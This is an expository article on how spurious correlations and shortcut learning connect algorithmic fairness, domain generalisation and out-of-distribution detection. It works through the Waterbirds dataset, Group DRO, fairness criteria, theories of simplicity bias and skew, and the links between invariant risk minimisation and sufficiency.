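# How spurious correlations connect fairness, domain generalisation and out-of-distribution detection

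## The shared problem and the terms used to describe it

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but can change elsewhere. The label is the correct answer for an input, such as the kind of animal in a photograph. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a model can do well by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a model has learned to use for prediction. The cow's shape is a core feature, which means it is related to the label wherever people use the model.

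Researchers have studied this fault mostly in separate fields. Algorithmic fairness concerns models that treat social groups differently or serve some of them worse. Domain generalisation means training a model on data from some sources, such as a few hospitals, so that it predicts well on data from sources it has never seen. Each source has its own distribution of inputs and labels and is called a domain, or an "environment" in many papers. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that the model should not classify, usually because their class was absent from training.

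Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of one underlying problem. In their smallest example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the objects moved. At least three rules fit the training images, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in those images favours shape, and testing on new images from the same source cannot distinguish the rules either. Shortcuts therefore go unnoticed, and only data that differ systematically from the training set can expose them.

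Their medical example has the same form. A model for detecting pneumonia in X-rays worked at the hospitals that supplied its training data but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could combine that with the hospital's prevalence of pneumonia (the share of its patients who had the disease).

Definitions of "spurious" vary. In statistics the word usually means correlation without causation. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *The Clever Hans Mirage*, define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. This wording is a little odd, since such an attribute causes problems by predicting the label very well in the training data. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) is more precise, saying that the feature correlates with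 the label in training but does not predict it in the minority groups. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define a spurious correlation as a non-causal one that differs in the test data. The definition given at the outset relies only on a change in the correlation, because that can be measured, while causation is hard to verify from a dataset.

### The Waterbirds data

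One dataset recurs throughout this literature. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) to study models that rely on an image's background instead of recognising the object. They cut birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull, puffin or mallard, or a landbird. In the training data, about 95% of each kind appear on the matching background.

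The background here is the attribute, the variable that should not drive the prediction. Some papers call it a nuisance. A group, in this line of work, consists of all examples with the same label and the same attribute value, which gives four groups. *ExMap* (2024) lists their sizes:

| Group | Training images | Test images | Prediction from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | right |
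| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | right |
| All | 4,795 | 5,794 | |

A rule that ignores the bird and labels every water scene "waterbird" and every land scene "landbird" is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. All 240 errors fall in two groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, where the rule is never right. On the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, its accuracy is exactly 50%.

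Even average test accuracy can hide this. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data, to estimate how the model would do on data like those it trained on. The background rule still scores 95% by that measure.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to do better. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the model f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples,

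(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ measures how wrong the prediction f(xᵢ) is, given the true label yᵢ. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that average.

How closely a real network follows the background rule depends on its training. Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on other pictures, and trained it on Waterbirds with ERM. After one pass through the data, its accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group, close to what the rule would give. When they trained until the network fitted every training image, it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The rule is therefore an extreme case, and most trained models use some mixture of bird and background.

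Their remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group:

minimise over f: max over groups g of the average loss of f on g.

With the same single pass through the data, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 6.7% to 86.0%, while average accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The method requires a group label for every training image, and most applications lack these labels.

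### One rule in the vocabulary of each field

Research on group robustness, which looks for models that work in every group, scores the background rule by its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group:

min over groups g of P(Ŷ = Y | G = g).

Here Y is the true label, Ŷ the prediction and G the group. The background rule scores zero.

Fairness research uses "group" differently, to mean everyone with the same attribute value, whatever their label. Let A be the attribute and Ŷ = 1 the positive prediction, such as a loan granted or a disease diagnosed. Most statistical fairness criteria are versions of three conditions, which lecture slides from the University of Toronto present as independence, separation and sufficiency.

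- Demographic parity (independence): the prediction is independent of the attribute. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′) for any two attribute values a and a′.
- Equalized odds (separation): the prediction is independent of the attribute once the true label is given, so error rates are equal. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′, Y = y) for each label y.
- Sufficiency: the label is independent of the attribute once the score R is given, so that a score means the same for everyone. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a′) for each score r.

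If the background is the attribute and "waterbird" is the positive answer, the background rule gives a positive answer for 100% of birds on water and 0% of birds on land, among both true waterbirds and true landbirds. The equalized-odds gap is therefore 100 percentage points for both labels, which is the maximum. The demographic-parity gap is also 100 points.

Although the rule relies purely on a shortcut, it does satisfy the fairness criterion of sufficiency within any single dataset. Its output corresponds exactly to the background, so once the output is known, the background adds no information about the label.

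A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, as *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which introduced the criterion, points out. But a perfect bird classifier violates demographic parity on the training set because of the make-up of the data. According to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), 85.2% of the training images with water show waterbirds, against 1.6% of those with land, and the classifier reproduces that difference of almost 84 points. On the balanced test set, the same classifier satisfies demographic parity, labelling 22.2% of the images on each background as waterbirds.

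*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) raises a related objection to demographic parity, which is that a model can satisfy it by giving positive outcomes to members of the disadvantaged group at random.

With two labels, equalized odds and worst-group accuracy both depend on the accuracies in the same four groups. Equalized odds compares these accuracies across backgrounds, while worst-group accuracy is the lowest of them. A classifier that is 60% accurate in every group therefore satisfies equalized odds but has a worst-group accuracy of only 60%. Barrainkua and colleagues list "mini-max" fairness, which aims to improve results for the worst-served people, separately from the criteria that call for equality.

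Domain generalisation concerns what happens when the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes. Suppose a second domain contains the same birds and the same scenes with the pairing reversed, so that 3,498 landbirds stand on water and 1,057 waterbirds on land. The background rule's accuracy would drop from 95% to 5%, while the accuracy of a classifier that used only the bird would not change. Liu and colleagues match particular kinds of shift to particular fairness criteria.

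Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection adds objects that are not birds. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) gives the example of a boat on water, which it calls a spurious OOD input because the class is new but the input has a familiar attribute. A cat indoors is a non-spurious OOD input, since neither the animal nor the setting appeared in training. A detector computes a score S(x) for each input x, accepts the input as familiar if S(x) is at or above a threshold, and flags it otherwise. If the score is the model's confidence and the model uses only the background, the boat gets the same score as a gull on water and passes as a waterbird.

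Two measures of detection recur. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half, so 50% is no better than chance. The positive cases can be the familiar inputs in detection, and in medicine they are the patients with the disease.

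If boats appear on the same mix of scenes as the birds, a score based purely on background has an FPR95 of 95% and an AUROC of 50%, which is no better than chance. The same score might do very well on indoor cats, because a kitchen looks like neither a lake nor a forest. Good results on inputs that differ from the training data in every respect are therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch boats. In experiments, Ming and colleagues found that inputs like the boats were much harder to detect.

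### Two uses of "out-of-distribution"

The phrase "out-of-distribution" continues to cause confusion. Ye and colleagues use "out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization" as another name for domain generalisation. Their overview of areas related to spurious correlations covers domain generalisation, group robustness, shortcut learning and simplicity bias (the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first), but has no entry for OOD detection.

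Generalisation and detection call for opposite behaviour. A model that generalises must label a waterbird correctly even in an unusual setting, such as a bamboo forest. If the input is a boat, the model must decline to predict, because neither of the two available labels is correct. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) says that detection concerns inputs that differ in meaning from the training classes, which the model should therefore not classify. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a good test of generalisation needs a well-defined intended solution, and they rule out testing on white noise because no answer would be right. White noise is still a good test for a detector, though probably an easy one.

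Confusing the two tasks causes a practical problem. A detector that flagged every bird in an unexpected setting would reject waterbirds on land, the group that generalisation researchers most want models to classify correctly.

### Where the analogy ends

The boat example illustrates part of the difference between the fields. The boat belongs to none of the four groups, so neither worst-group accuracy nor equalized odds measures how a model handles it. A model could classify all four groups perfectly and still call the boat a waterbird, because it learned to tell gulls from sparrows without learning what makes something a bird. Removing a shortcut may well help out-of-distribution detection, but experiments have to show that it does.

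Fairness raises a harder problem. In Waterbirds, the background is irrelevant by design, because the label comes from the species and Sagawa and colleagues chose the scene. They also used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and sex as the attribute. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. The structure is the same as in Waterbirds, and treating sex as a nuisance still seems reasonable, since you can see a person's hair colour without knowing their sex.

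*ExMap* generalises from cases like this in its supplement, which describes sensitive attributes in fair clustering as a special type of spurious correlation with no causal relation to the task. In medicine that is often false. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, and the difference is not an artefact of data collection. A model barred from using sex would discard information that helps patients of both sexes. Because prevalence differs, even a perfect diagnosis would violate demographic parity. Whether a model's use of sex is a shortcut or medically sound depends on how sex relates to the disease, which cannot be determined from correlations alone.

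Fairness also rests on a value judgement that bird classification does not involve. Spurious correlations are a problem in bird classification because they are unreliable, but discrimination can be wrong even when the correlation behind it is perfectly reliable. If every employer in a country preferred men, sex would predict hiring in every domain, and a model would not score worse on a test of domain generalisation for using it.

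Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon, trained on past human decisions, that favoured men and could infer an applicant's sex from the name of an all-women college. They count this as shortcut learning, but say that the term covers "some—but not all" problems of unfair decision-making. The hiring tool is arguably a borderline case, because its labels recorded earlier preferences. Equalized odds does not protect against biased labels because, as Barrainkua and colleagues note, criteria that condition on the true label assume that the label is free of bias.

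The choice of attribute also differs. An engineer picks the background after seeing a model fail on it. In fairness work, the attributes often come from law. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which Barrainkua and colleagues quote, lists sex, race, religion, disability, age and other grounds. The choice of fairness criterion is also partly moral. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) recasts demographic parity, equalized odds and several other criteria as special cases of equality of opportunity, so preferring one means taking a position on what people are owed.

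## Theory of why training prefers shortcuts and why small groups pay for it

The label of a Waterbirds image comes from the bird's species, so a network could in principle classify every training image from the bird alone, with training error no higher than that of a network that used the background. Trained models use the background even though ERM does not require it.

*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) sorts existing explanations into two kinds. Some assume that the core feature predicts the label imperfectly, so the shortcut adds information, while others assume that the shortcut is easier to learn. The paper then shows that models can fail even when neither assumption holds.

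### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to learn simple rules when more complex ones fit the data equally well. Researchers often consider it a virtue, because simple rules tend to hold up on new data from the same source. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. One piece is enough if positive examples lie above 0.1 and negative ones below −0.1, but the boundary needs four if the two classes alternate in five bands along a line.

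They trained networks on data in which every one of several features predicted the label perfectly, then replaced the values of chosen features with random draws. Randomising the simplest feature reduced accuracy to chance, while randomising all the others had no effect, even when there were 249. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained on the same number of examples without the simple one.

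The result also held for images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. In another test, the simple feature predicted the label for only 95% of examples, while the complex features predicted it for all of them. The networks still used the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data, so the bias can reduce accuracy even when the new data come from the same domain.

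Randomising the complex features also barely changed the networks' output scores. Shah and colleagues inferred that OOD detectors based on such scores may fail too, as in the example of the boat on water.

It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, pointed out that the demonstrations used semi-synthetic datasets because the field had no general definition of a feature. Even in the digit-and-photograph case, the networks' highest-ranked components do respond to the photograph, according to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026). "Simple" can also mean different things. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) finds that, on images that differ mainly in texture, models rely on a few coarse, low-frequency patterns although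 the many fine ones predict better. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) instead stresses features with the greatest variance, which are often colours or backgrounds.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, traced training in a small case. The label is the exclusive-or of two binary inputs, so neither predicts it alone, but a third input matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. A two-layer network learns the third input first, and the weight on that input grows exponentially. Once the network confidently classifies the majority of examples, where the third input matches the label, they produce little loss and learning slows, so the exclusive-or signal remains suppressed. Accuracy tends to 100% in the majority and 0% in the minority, even with enough data to learn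 the exclusive-or if the shortcut were absent.

The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core rule as well, without forgetting the shortcut. Whether the network learns the core rule matters for repair, because retraining the last layer can give more weight to a core feature only if the network has already learned it.

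### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues designed "easy-to-learn" tasks to remove simplicity as an explanation for why models use shortcuts. In these tasks, a linear boundary on the core feature predicts the label perfectly, and the core feature's distribution is the same in every domain. The shortcut takes two values, does not match the label on some training examples, and is independent of the core feature once the label is known. The input also presents the two features separately, so the model does not have to disentangle them.

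The smallest such task has four possible points. Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The core feature x_c equals y. The background x_s equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise. A linear classifier computes

h(x) = w_c x_c + w_s x_s

and predicts the sign of the result. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights, measured by their sum of squares, for which y·h(x) is at least 1 on every training example. Here that gives w_c = 1 and w_s = 0. The classifier ignores the background even if p is 0.99, so this toy version does not reproduce the failure at all.

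Nagarajan and colleagues found, with both digits and photographs, that a classifier needed larger weights to separate the training examples by core features alone as the number of examples grew. They did not prove why, but suspected that larger samples contain more hard cases. Separating a small minority group by core features therefore takes much smaller weights than separating the full dataset, a difference they named geometric skew.

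Suppose, for illustration, that the hardest majority examples have x_c = 0.2y and x_s = y, while the hardest minority examples have x_c = y and x_s = −y.

- With the core feature alone, the classifier needs 0.2w_c ≥ 1, so w_c = 5 and the sum of squares is 25.
- With both features, it needs 0.2w_c + w_s ≥ 1 and w_c − w_s ≥ 1. The smallest solution is w_c = 5/3 and w_s = 2/3, with a sum of squares of about 3.2.

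The max-margin classifier is therefore the second one. It gets every training example right. But if a hard cow (x_c = 0.2) stands on sand (x_s = −1), then h = 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 and the classifier misclassifies it as a camel.

Nagarajan and colleagues proved bounds on the shortcut's weight for any easy task. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the minority by core features, divided by the size needed for the whole dataset. If the shortcut takes the values ±1, then

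1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1.

In the example, r is 0.2, and w_s = 0.67 lies between its bounds of 0.11 and 4. As the minority shrinks, r falls towards zero and the lower bound on w_s rises towards 1. Reversing the background then changes the output by about 2, enough to overturn a margin of 1. With groups of equal size, r is close to 1 and the shortcut's weight is close to zero.

### Statistical skew

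The four-point task has no geometric skew, but a classifier trained on it for a limited time still uses the background. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. With the exponential loss, exp(−y·h(x)), and initial weights near zero, all examples start with about the same loss and pull on the weights equally. The average pull on w_c is 1, and the average pull on w_s is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If p is 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the first step gives the background 90% as much weight as the animal.

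Later steps correct this very slowly. Minority examples now have a higher loss, so each contributes a larger gradient. The background's weight settles where the minority's total gradient balances the majority's, at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.5 for p = 0.95. The core feature's weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the training time t. The ratio of the shortcut's weight to the core feature's therefore falls as 1/ln t, so training for a million steps instead of a thousand only halves it. Nagarajan and colleagues proved this rate for easy tasks without geometric skew, with a factor that increases with p.

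In the four-point task, the leftover weight causes no errors as long as backgrounds are as strong at test time as in training, because w_c always exceeds w_s. Errors appear if the background becomes stronger.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, they made two copies of every image, one with the shortcut matching the label and one with it reversed. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the reversed ones ten to one. Duplication adds no new points, so the geometry stays the same, but networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the shortcut, both for digits and for photographs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves that, in a linearised network, the shortcut is ahead of the core feature early in training if its signal is strong enough relative to the core feature's.

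### Larger models and memorised exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied models much larger than needed to fit every training example. They used reweighted training, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data so that all groups count equally.

When networks were trained with reweighting, larger ones did worse on the smallest groups. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Widening it until it fitted the training data perfectly raised this error above 60%, even though average error fell. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% among small models and 42.4% among models with no training error. The groups with the highest error were blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, the smallest group in each dataset,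 even though the large models had classified all their training examples correctly. Under ERM, worst-group error was high at every model size.

Sagawa and colleagues explain why training prefers shortcuts by counting how many examples a model must memorise. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the minority examples, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise every example, in any group, whose core feature is misleading. In Waterbirds, the background rule leaves 240 exceptions, or 5% of the training images. By this count, using the bird requires less memorisation only if the model would misread fewer than 5% of the birds.

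They made the argument exact in a linear model with many extra noise features. Each example has its own noise pattern, nearly at right angles to all the others, so a weight placed on one pattern fixes one prediction and barely affects the rest. If n is the number of training examples and n_min the number in the minority, the smallest sums of squared weights behave as follows for some positive constants a, b and c:

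- shortcut plus memorisation: at most a + b·n_min
- core feature plus memorisation: at least c·n

When the minority group is small enough, a large model relies on the shortcut. The theorem gives a worst-group error of at least two thirds for a large model and below one quarter for a small reweighted one. It requires a majority share of at least 99.95%, far more extreme than in Waterbirds, but simulations showed the same pattern at 90%. The pattern disappeared when the groups were balanced.

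The account also explains why reweighting fails. A large linear model trained to fit every example ends up at the max-margin classifier however the examples are weighted. Deleting majority examples should help, because a model that used the core feature would then have fewer of them to memorise. It did help on CelebA. Balancing the groups by deletion left only 3.4% of the training images, yet a large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as that of the small reweighted network trained on all the images.

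### Protected groups with little data

Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, had already applied similar reasoning to fairness. He considers tasks in which people would label an image the same way in every domain. If the domains also cover the same range of images, ERM with unlimited data and capacity would learn the right rule. When ERM fails on such tasks, data or capacity must therefore be limited, and he believes the main limit is usually data. When data is limited, many solutions fit the training set, and training tends to pick one that needs little capacity. For example, detecting the texture of grass takes less capacity than detecting the shape of a cow.

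Protected groups often have fewer examples, so they contribute less to the total loss. Arjovsky argues that the result depends more on the bias towards simple correlations when there is less data. His example is Google's image tagger, which in 2015 labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. He attributes this to a spurious correlation involving dark skin, but does not test the explanation.

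CelebA provides a partial test, since its smallest group, blond men, is a demographic one. The results support the general idea but complicate the details. In large networks, giving blond men equal weight in the loss did not protect them, but removing photographs of other people did, even though no photographs of blond men were added. The number of blond men relative to the majority seems to have mattered, rather than their weight in the loss or their number alone.

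Other evidence is weaker or points to a different cause. Rodriguez-Alvarez (2026), in *Fairness is Not Flat*, trained networks to predict income from US census data. Changing a low-income person's marital status to "Husband" altered 21.18% of predictions, and 7.66% after he removed capital gains, a strong linear predictor, from the inputs. This short, single-author study does not vary the size of any group, so it does not test Arjovsky's claim. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that simplicity bias can widen gaps between groups even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, because one group is harder to model. None of these studies runs a direct test, which would change only the number of people from one demographic group in the training set.

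### A shortcut as a shorter rule

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, define a shortcut without mentioning groups or attributes. Let |f| be the length of the shortest description of a rule f in some fixed language, 𝒳 the set of training inputs and f* the intended rule. A shortcut is a rule r such that

r(x) = f*(x) for every x in 𝒳, and |r| < |f*|.

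A learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its data will never choose f* if such an r exists. This does no harm on new inputs from the same source, because a short rule that fits many examples is probably accurate on those too.

In their example, the task is to accept balanced strings, which consist of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. The training set contains every string of up to four binary digits, and only two of these are balanced, 01 and 0011. The rule "accept 01 and 0011" classifies every training string correctly and can be shorter than a general procedure for comparing the two counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111. More strings of the same lengths would not help, because the training set already contains them all.

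No minority group exists here, because the shortcut has no exceptions in training. The background rule for Waterbirds does not meet the definition because it has exceptions. The rule "use the background, except for these 240 images" would meet it if listing those images took less space than describing how waterbirds look. That rule is close to the memorising solution of Sagawa and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic expressions. They compared recursive models, which solve each sub-problem in a separate context, with ordinary chain-of-thought models, which keep all earlier steps in context. They planted six different shortcuts in those earlier steps, such as an intermediate value that always equalled the final answer. Chain-of-thought models were at least 99.7% accurate while the shortcut held. Once it broke, their accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and between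 69.7% and 99.3% of their answers matched the shortcut. The recursive models stayed between 86.0% and 99.7% accurate, but the experimenters had deliberately hidden the planted cue from them, and in most applications nobody knows in advance which part of the input to hide.

### When more data does not help

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict when a learner will abandon a shortcut. The total cost of a rule is its own length L plus N·D, where N is the number of training examples and D the number of extra bits per example caused by its imperfect predictions. If the core rule is longer but predicts better, it becomes the cheaper one at

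N = (L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core).

If the core rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch comes at 20,000 examples. This agrees with Arjovsky's view that enough data solves the problem, but only when the core rule predicts better. Marty and colleagues also describe a later switch in the wrong direction, where a very large dataset justifies a complicated rule that recognises the domain and exploits its peculiarities, much as the pneumonia model recognised hospitals. Neural networks followed the predicted sequence of rules on a benchmark the researchers adapted from Colored MNIST, a dataset of tinted digits.

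The optimistic prediction fails when the core feature is noisy. Suppose the core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time in every domain, the shortcut agrees 90% of the time in training, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the shortcut is more likely to be right, so the most accurate classifier always follows it. That classifier has 90% accuracy on average but 0% in the minority groups, while the core feature alone would give 80% in every group. The denominator in the formula above is then negative, which means the switch never happens.

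Nagarajan and colleagues excluded this case to show that models fail even without it. The case is probably common in practice, for instance when a scan is ambiguous but the hospital that produced it is obvious. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off, in which relying on a spurious correlation can lower the error on data like the training data. More data from the same source cannot correct a model that is already the best possible for that source. Correcting it requires data in which the correlation is different, or someone who knows which feature to distrust.

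## Theory linking fairness criteria to methods for unseen domains

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) pointed out in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that researchers in domain generalisation and fairness often make the same calculation. They compute a statistic, such as a model's average loss, for every value of a variable e, and then either equalise the results or improve the worst one. In fairness, e is membership of a social group, while in domain generalisation it is the training domain, and researchers compare several domains to find correlations that vary.

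The table below adapts their list. R_e(f) is the risk (expected loss) of a model f in e, and Φ(X) stands for the features the model computes from an input X.

| Aim | Formula | Method for unseen domains | Fairness counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal risk | R_e(f) is the same for every e | Risk extrapolation (REx) | CVaR fairness, named after a financial measure of average loss in the worst cases |
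| Lowest worst-case risk, e known | minimise the maximum of R_e(f) over e | Group DRO | Mini-max fairness |
| Lowest worst-case risk, e unknown | minimise the maximum of E_q[ℓ] over distributions q near the training data | Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) | Fairness without demographics |
| Equal label expectation given the features | E[Y ∣ Φ(X) = h, e] is the same for every e | Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Sufficiency |
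| Equal predictions given the label | E[Ŷ ∣ Y = y, e] is the same for every e | Conditional adversarial training | Equalized odds |

Creager and colleagues leave the cell for mini-max fairness empty, so that entry is added here. The last formula also differs from theirs, which conditions on both the features and the label. Because the features determine a model's prediction, their version would hold for any model.

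### Equal risk and worst-case risk

Group DRO can use domains as its groups, just as it uses groups such as waterbirds on land. It minimises the highest risk among the training domains. No mixture of those domains can have a higher risk than this, because a mixture's risk is a weighted average of theirs. This guarantee does not extend to other domains.

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, extended the range by allowing negative weights. The minimax version of their method is

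minimise over f: max over λ of Σ_e λ_e R_e(f), where Σ_e λ_e = 1 and every λ_e ≥ λ_min.

Setting λ_min to zero gives Group DRO, and negative values add hypothetical domains that lie beyond the training ones. They found a second version simpler and more stable. It adds up the risks and penalises their variance:

minimise over f: Σ_e R_e(f) + β·Var(R_1(f), …, R_m(f)).

A version of Colored MNIST from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference from Group DRO. The label records whether a digit is 5 or higher, with a random 25% of the labels reversed. The digit's colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

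Suppose one classifier uses only colour and another uses only shape. The colour classifier has error rates of 20% and 10% in the two training domains, and the shape classifier has 25% in both. Group DRO selects the colour classifier because its worst error rate, 20%, is below 25%. In risk extrapolation with λ_min = −1, the worst weights for the colour classifier are 2 on the first domain and −1 on the second, which give a weighted error of 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%. This is the error rate it would have in a domain where colour agreed with the label 70% of the time. The shape classifier's weighted error is still 25%, so risk extrapolation selects the shape classifier.

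In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, test accuracy was 17.1% with ERM, 22.3% with Group DRO and 68.7% with the variance penalty. A classifier using shape alone could reach 75%. However, some of their scores depended on tuning with data from the test domain, which a user would not have.

With two domains, the minimax version reduces to the higher risk plus a multiple of the gap |R_1 − R_2|, which Williamson and Menon proposed as a measure of unfairness in 2019. Fairness researchers treat equal risk as the goal, whereas Krueger and colleagues use it to find stable features. They proved that equalising risk makes a model predict from the causes of the label if domains differ only through interventions on the inputs and the label is equally noisy in every domain. In the linear case, three different interventions on each input are enough, because a wrong model with equal risks would have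 to satisfy a quadratic equation at all three, and a quadratic has at most two solutions.

Equal noise is a strong assumption. If the lowest achievable error is 5% in one hospital and 20% in another, perhaps because the second has older scanners, a model can equalise risk only by performing much worse than it could in the first. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that REx can force equally bad predictions everywhere. Using equal risk as a fairness criterion causes the same problem when a disease is harder to diagnose in one sex.

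DRO can work without group labels by minimising the highest loss over all distributions within a set distance of the training data. Fairness researchers have used it, for example, where a group's average loss affects whether its members keep using a system. Creager and colleagues instead use a trained model's behaviour to infer how to divide the data.

Large networks pose a problem for all these objectives. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO alone failed on networks able to fit every training example, since a network with no training loss also has none in its worst group. Adding a stronger penalty on the weights, or stopping training early, improved worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The same reasoning applies to the other objectives in the table, because a network that classifies every training example correctly and with full confidence has equal risks, equal error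 rates and a perfectly calibrated score on the training set, whether it learned to recognise the bird or relied on the background and memorised the exceptions.

### Invariant risk minimisation and sufficiency

IRM looks for features on which one classifier w is optimal in every training domain:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising R_e(w∘Φ) in every e.

The link to sufficiency follows from what an optimal classifier is. Suppose the loss is the squared error and the model predicts the value v whenever the features equal h. Its expected loss on those inputs in domain e is

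E[(Y − v)² | Φ(X) = h, e] = Var(Y | h, e) + (E[Y | h, e] − v)².

The variance does not depend on v, so the best prediction is v = E[Y | h, e]. A single classifier can therefore be optimal in domains e and e′ only if

E[Y | h, e] = E[Y | h, e′] for every h that occurs in both.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, leads to the same condition. When labels are 0 or 1, the expectation is the probability of a positive label. If h is a score and e is a social group, the condition is the definition of sufficiency.

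Because the IRM condition compares domains only on feature values that occur in both, a shortcut that identifies the domain can satisfy it. For example, the pneumonia model recognised hospitals from a metal token on the scan. If each hospital has its own token and Φ includes it, no value of Φ(X) occurs in both hospitals. One classifier can then be optimal in both by associating each token with that hospital's pneumonia prevalence. A model that explicitly uses a person's sex can likewise satisfy sufficiency with respect to sex. IRM excludes a shortcut only when the same values appear in several domains with different label frequencies, as the colours do in Colored MNIST.

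The constrained problem is hard to solve because every constraint contains an optimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty, known as IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1‖²].

Here Φ is the whole predictor and w is a single number that multiplies its output. If scaling the output slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some domain, the gradient in that domain is nonzero and the penalty is positive. The weight λ balances invariance against accuracy.

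This penalty is weaker than the condition it replaces. For squared error the gradient is 2(E[Φ²] − E[ΦY]), a single number per domain, while sufficiency must hold at every value of the score. Suppose half the people in each of two domains get a score of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. In one domain the scores are accurate, and 20% and 80% of these people have the positive label. In the other domain the shares are 60% and 70%. Sufficiency fails badly, but the penalty is zero in both domains, because in the second

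0.2 × (0.2 − 0.6) + 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.

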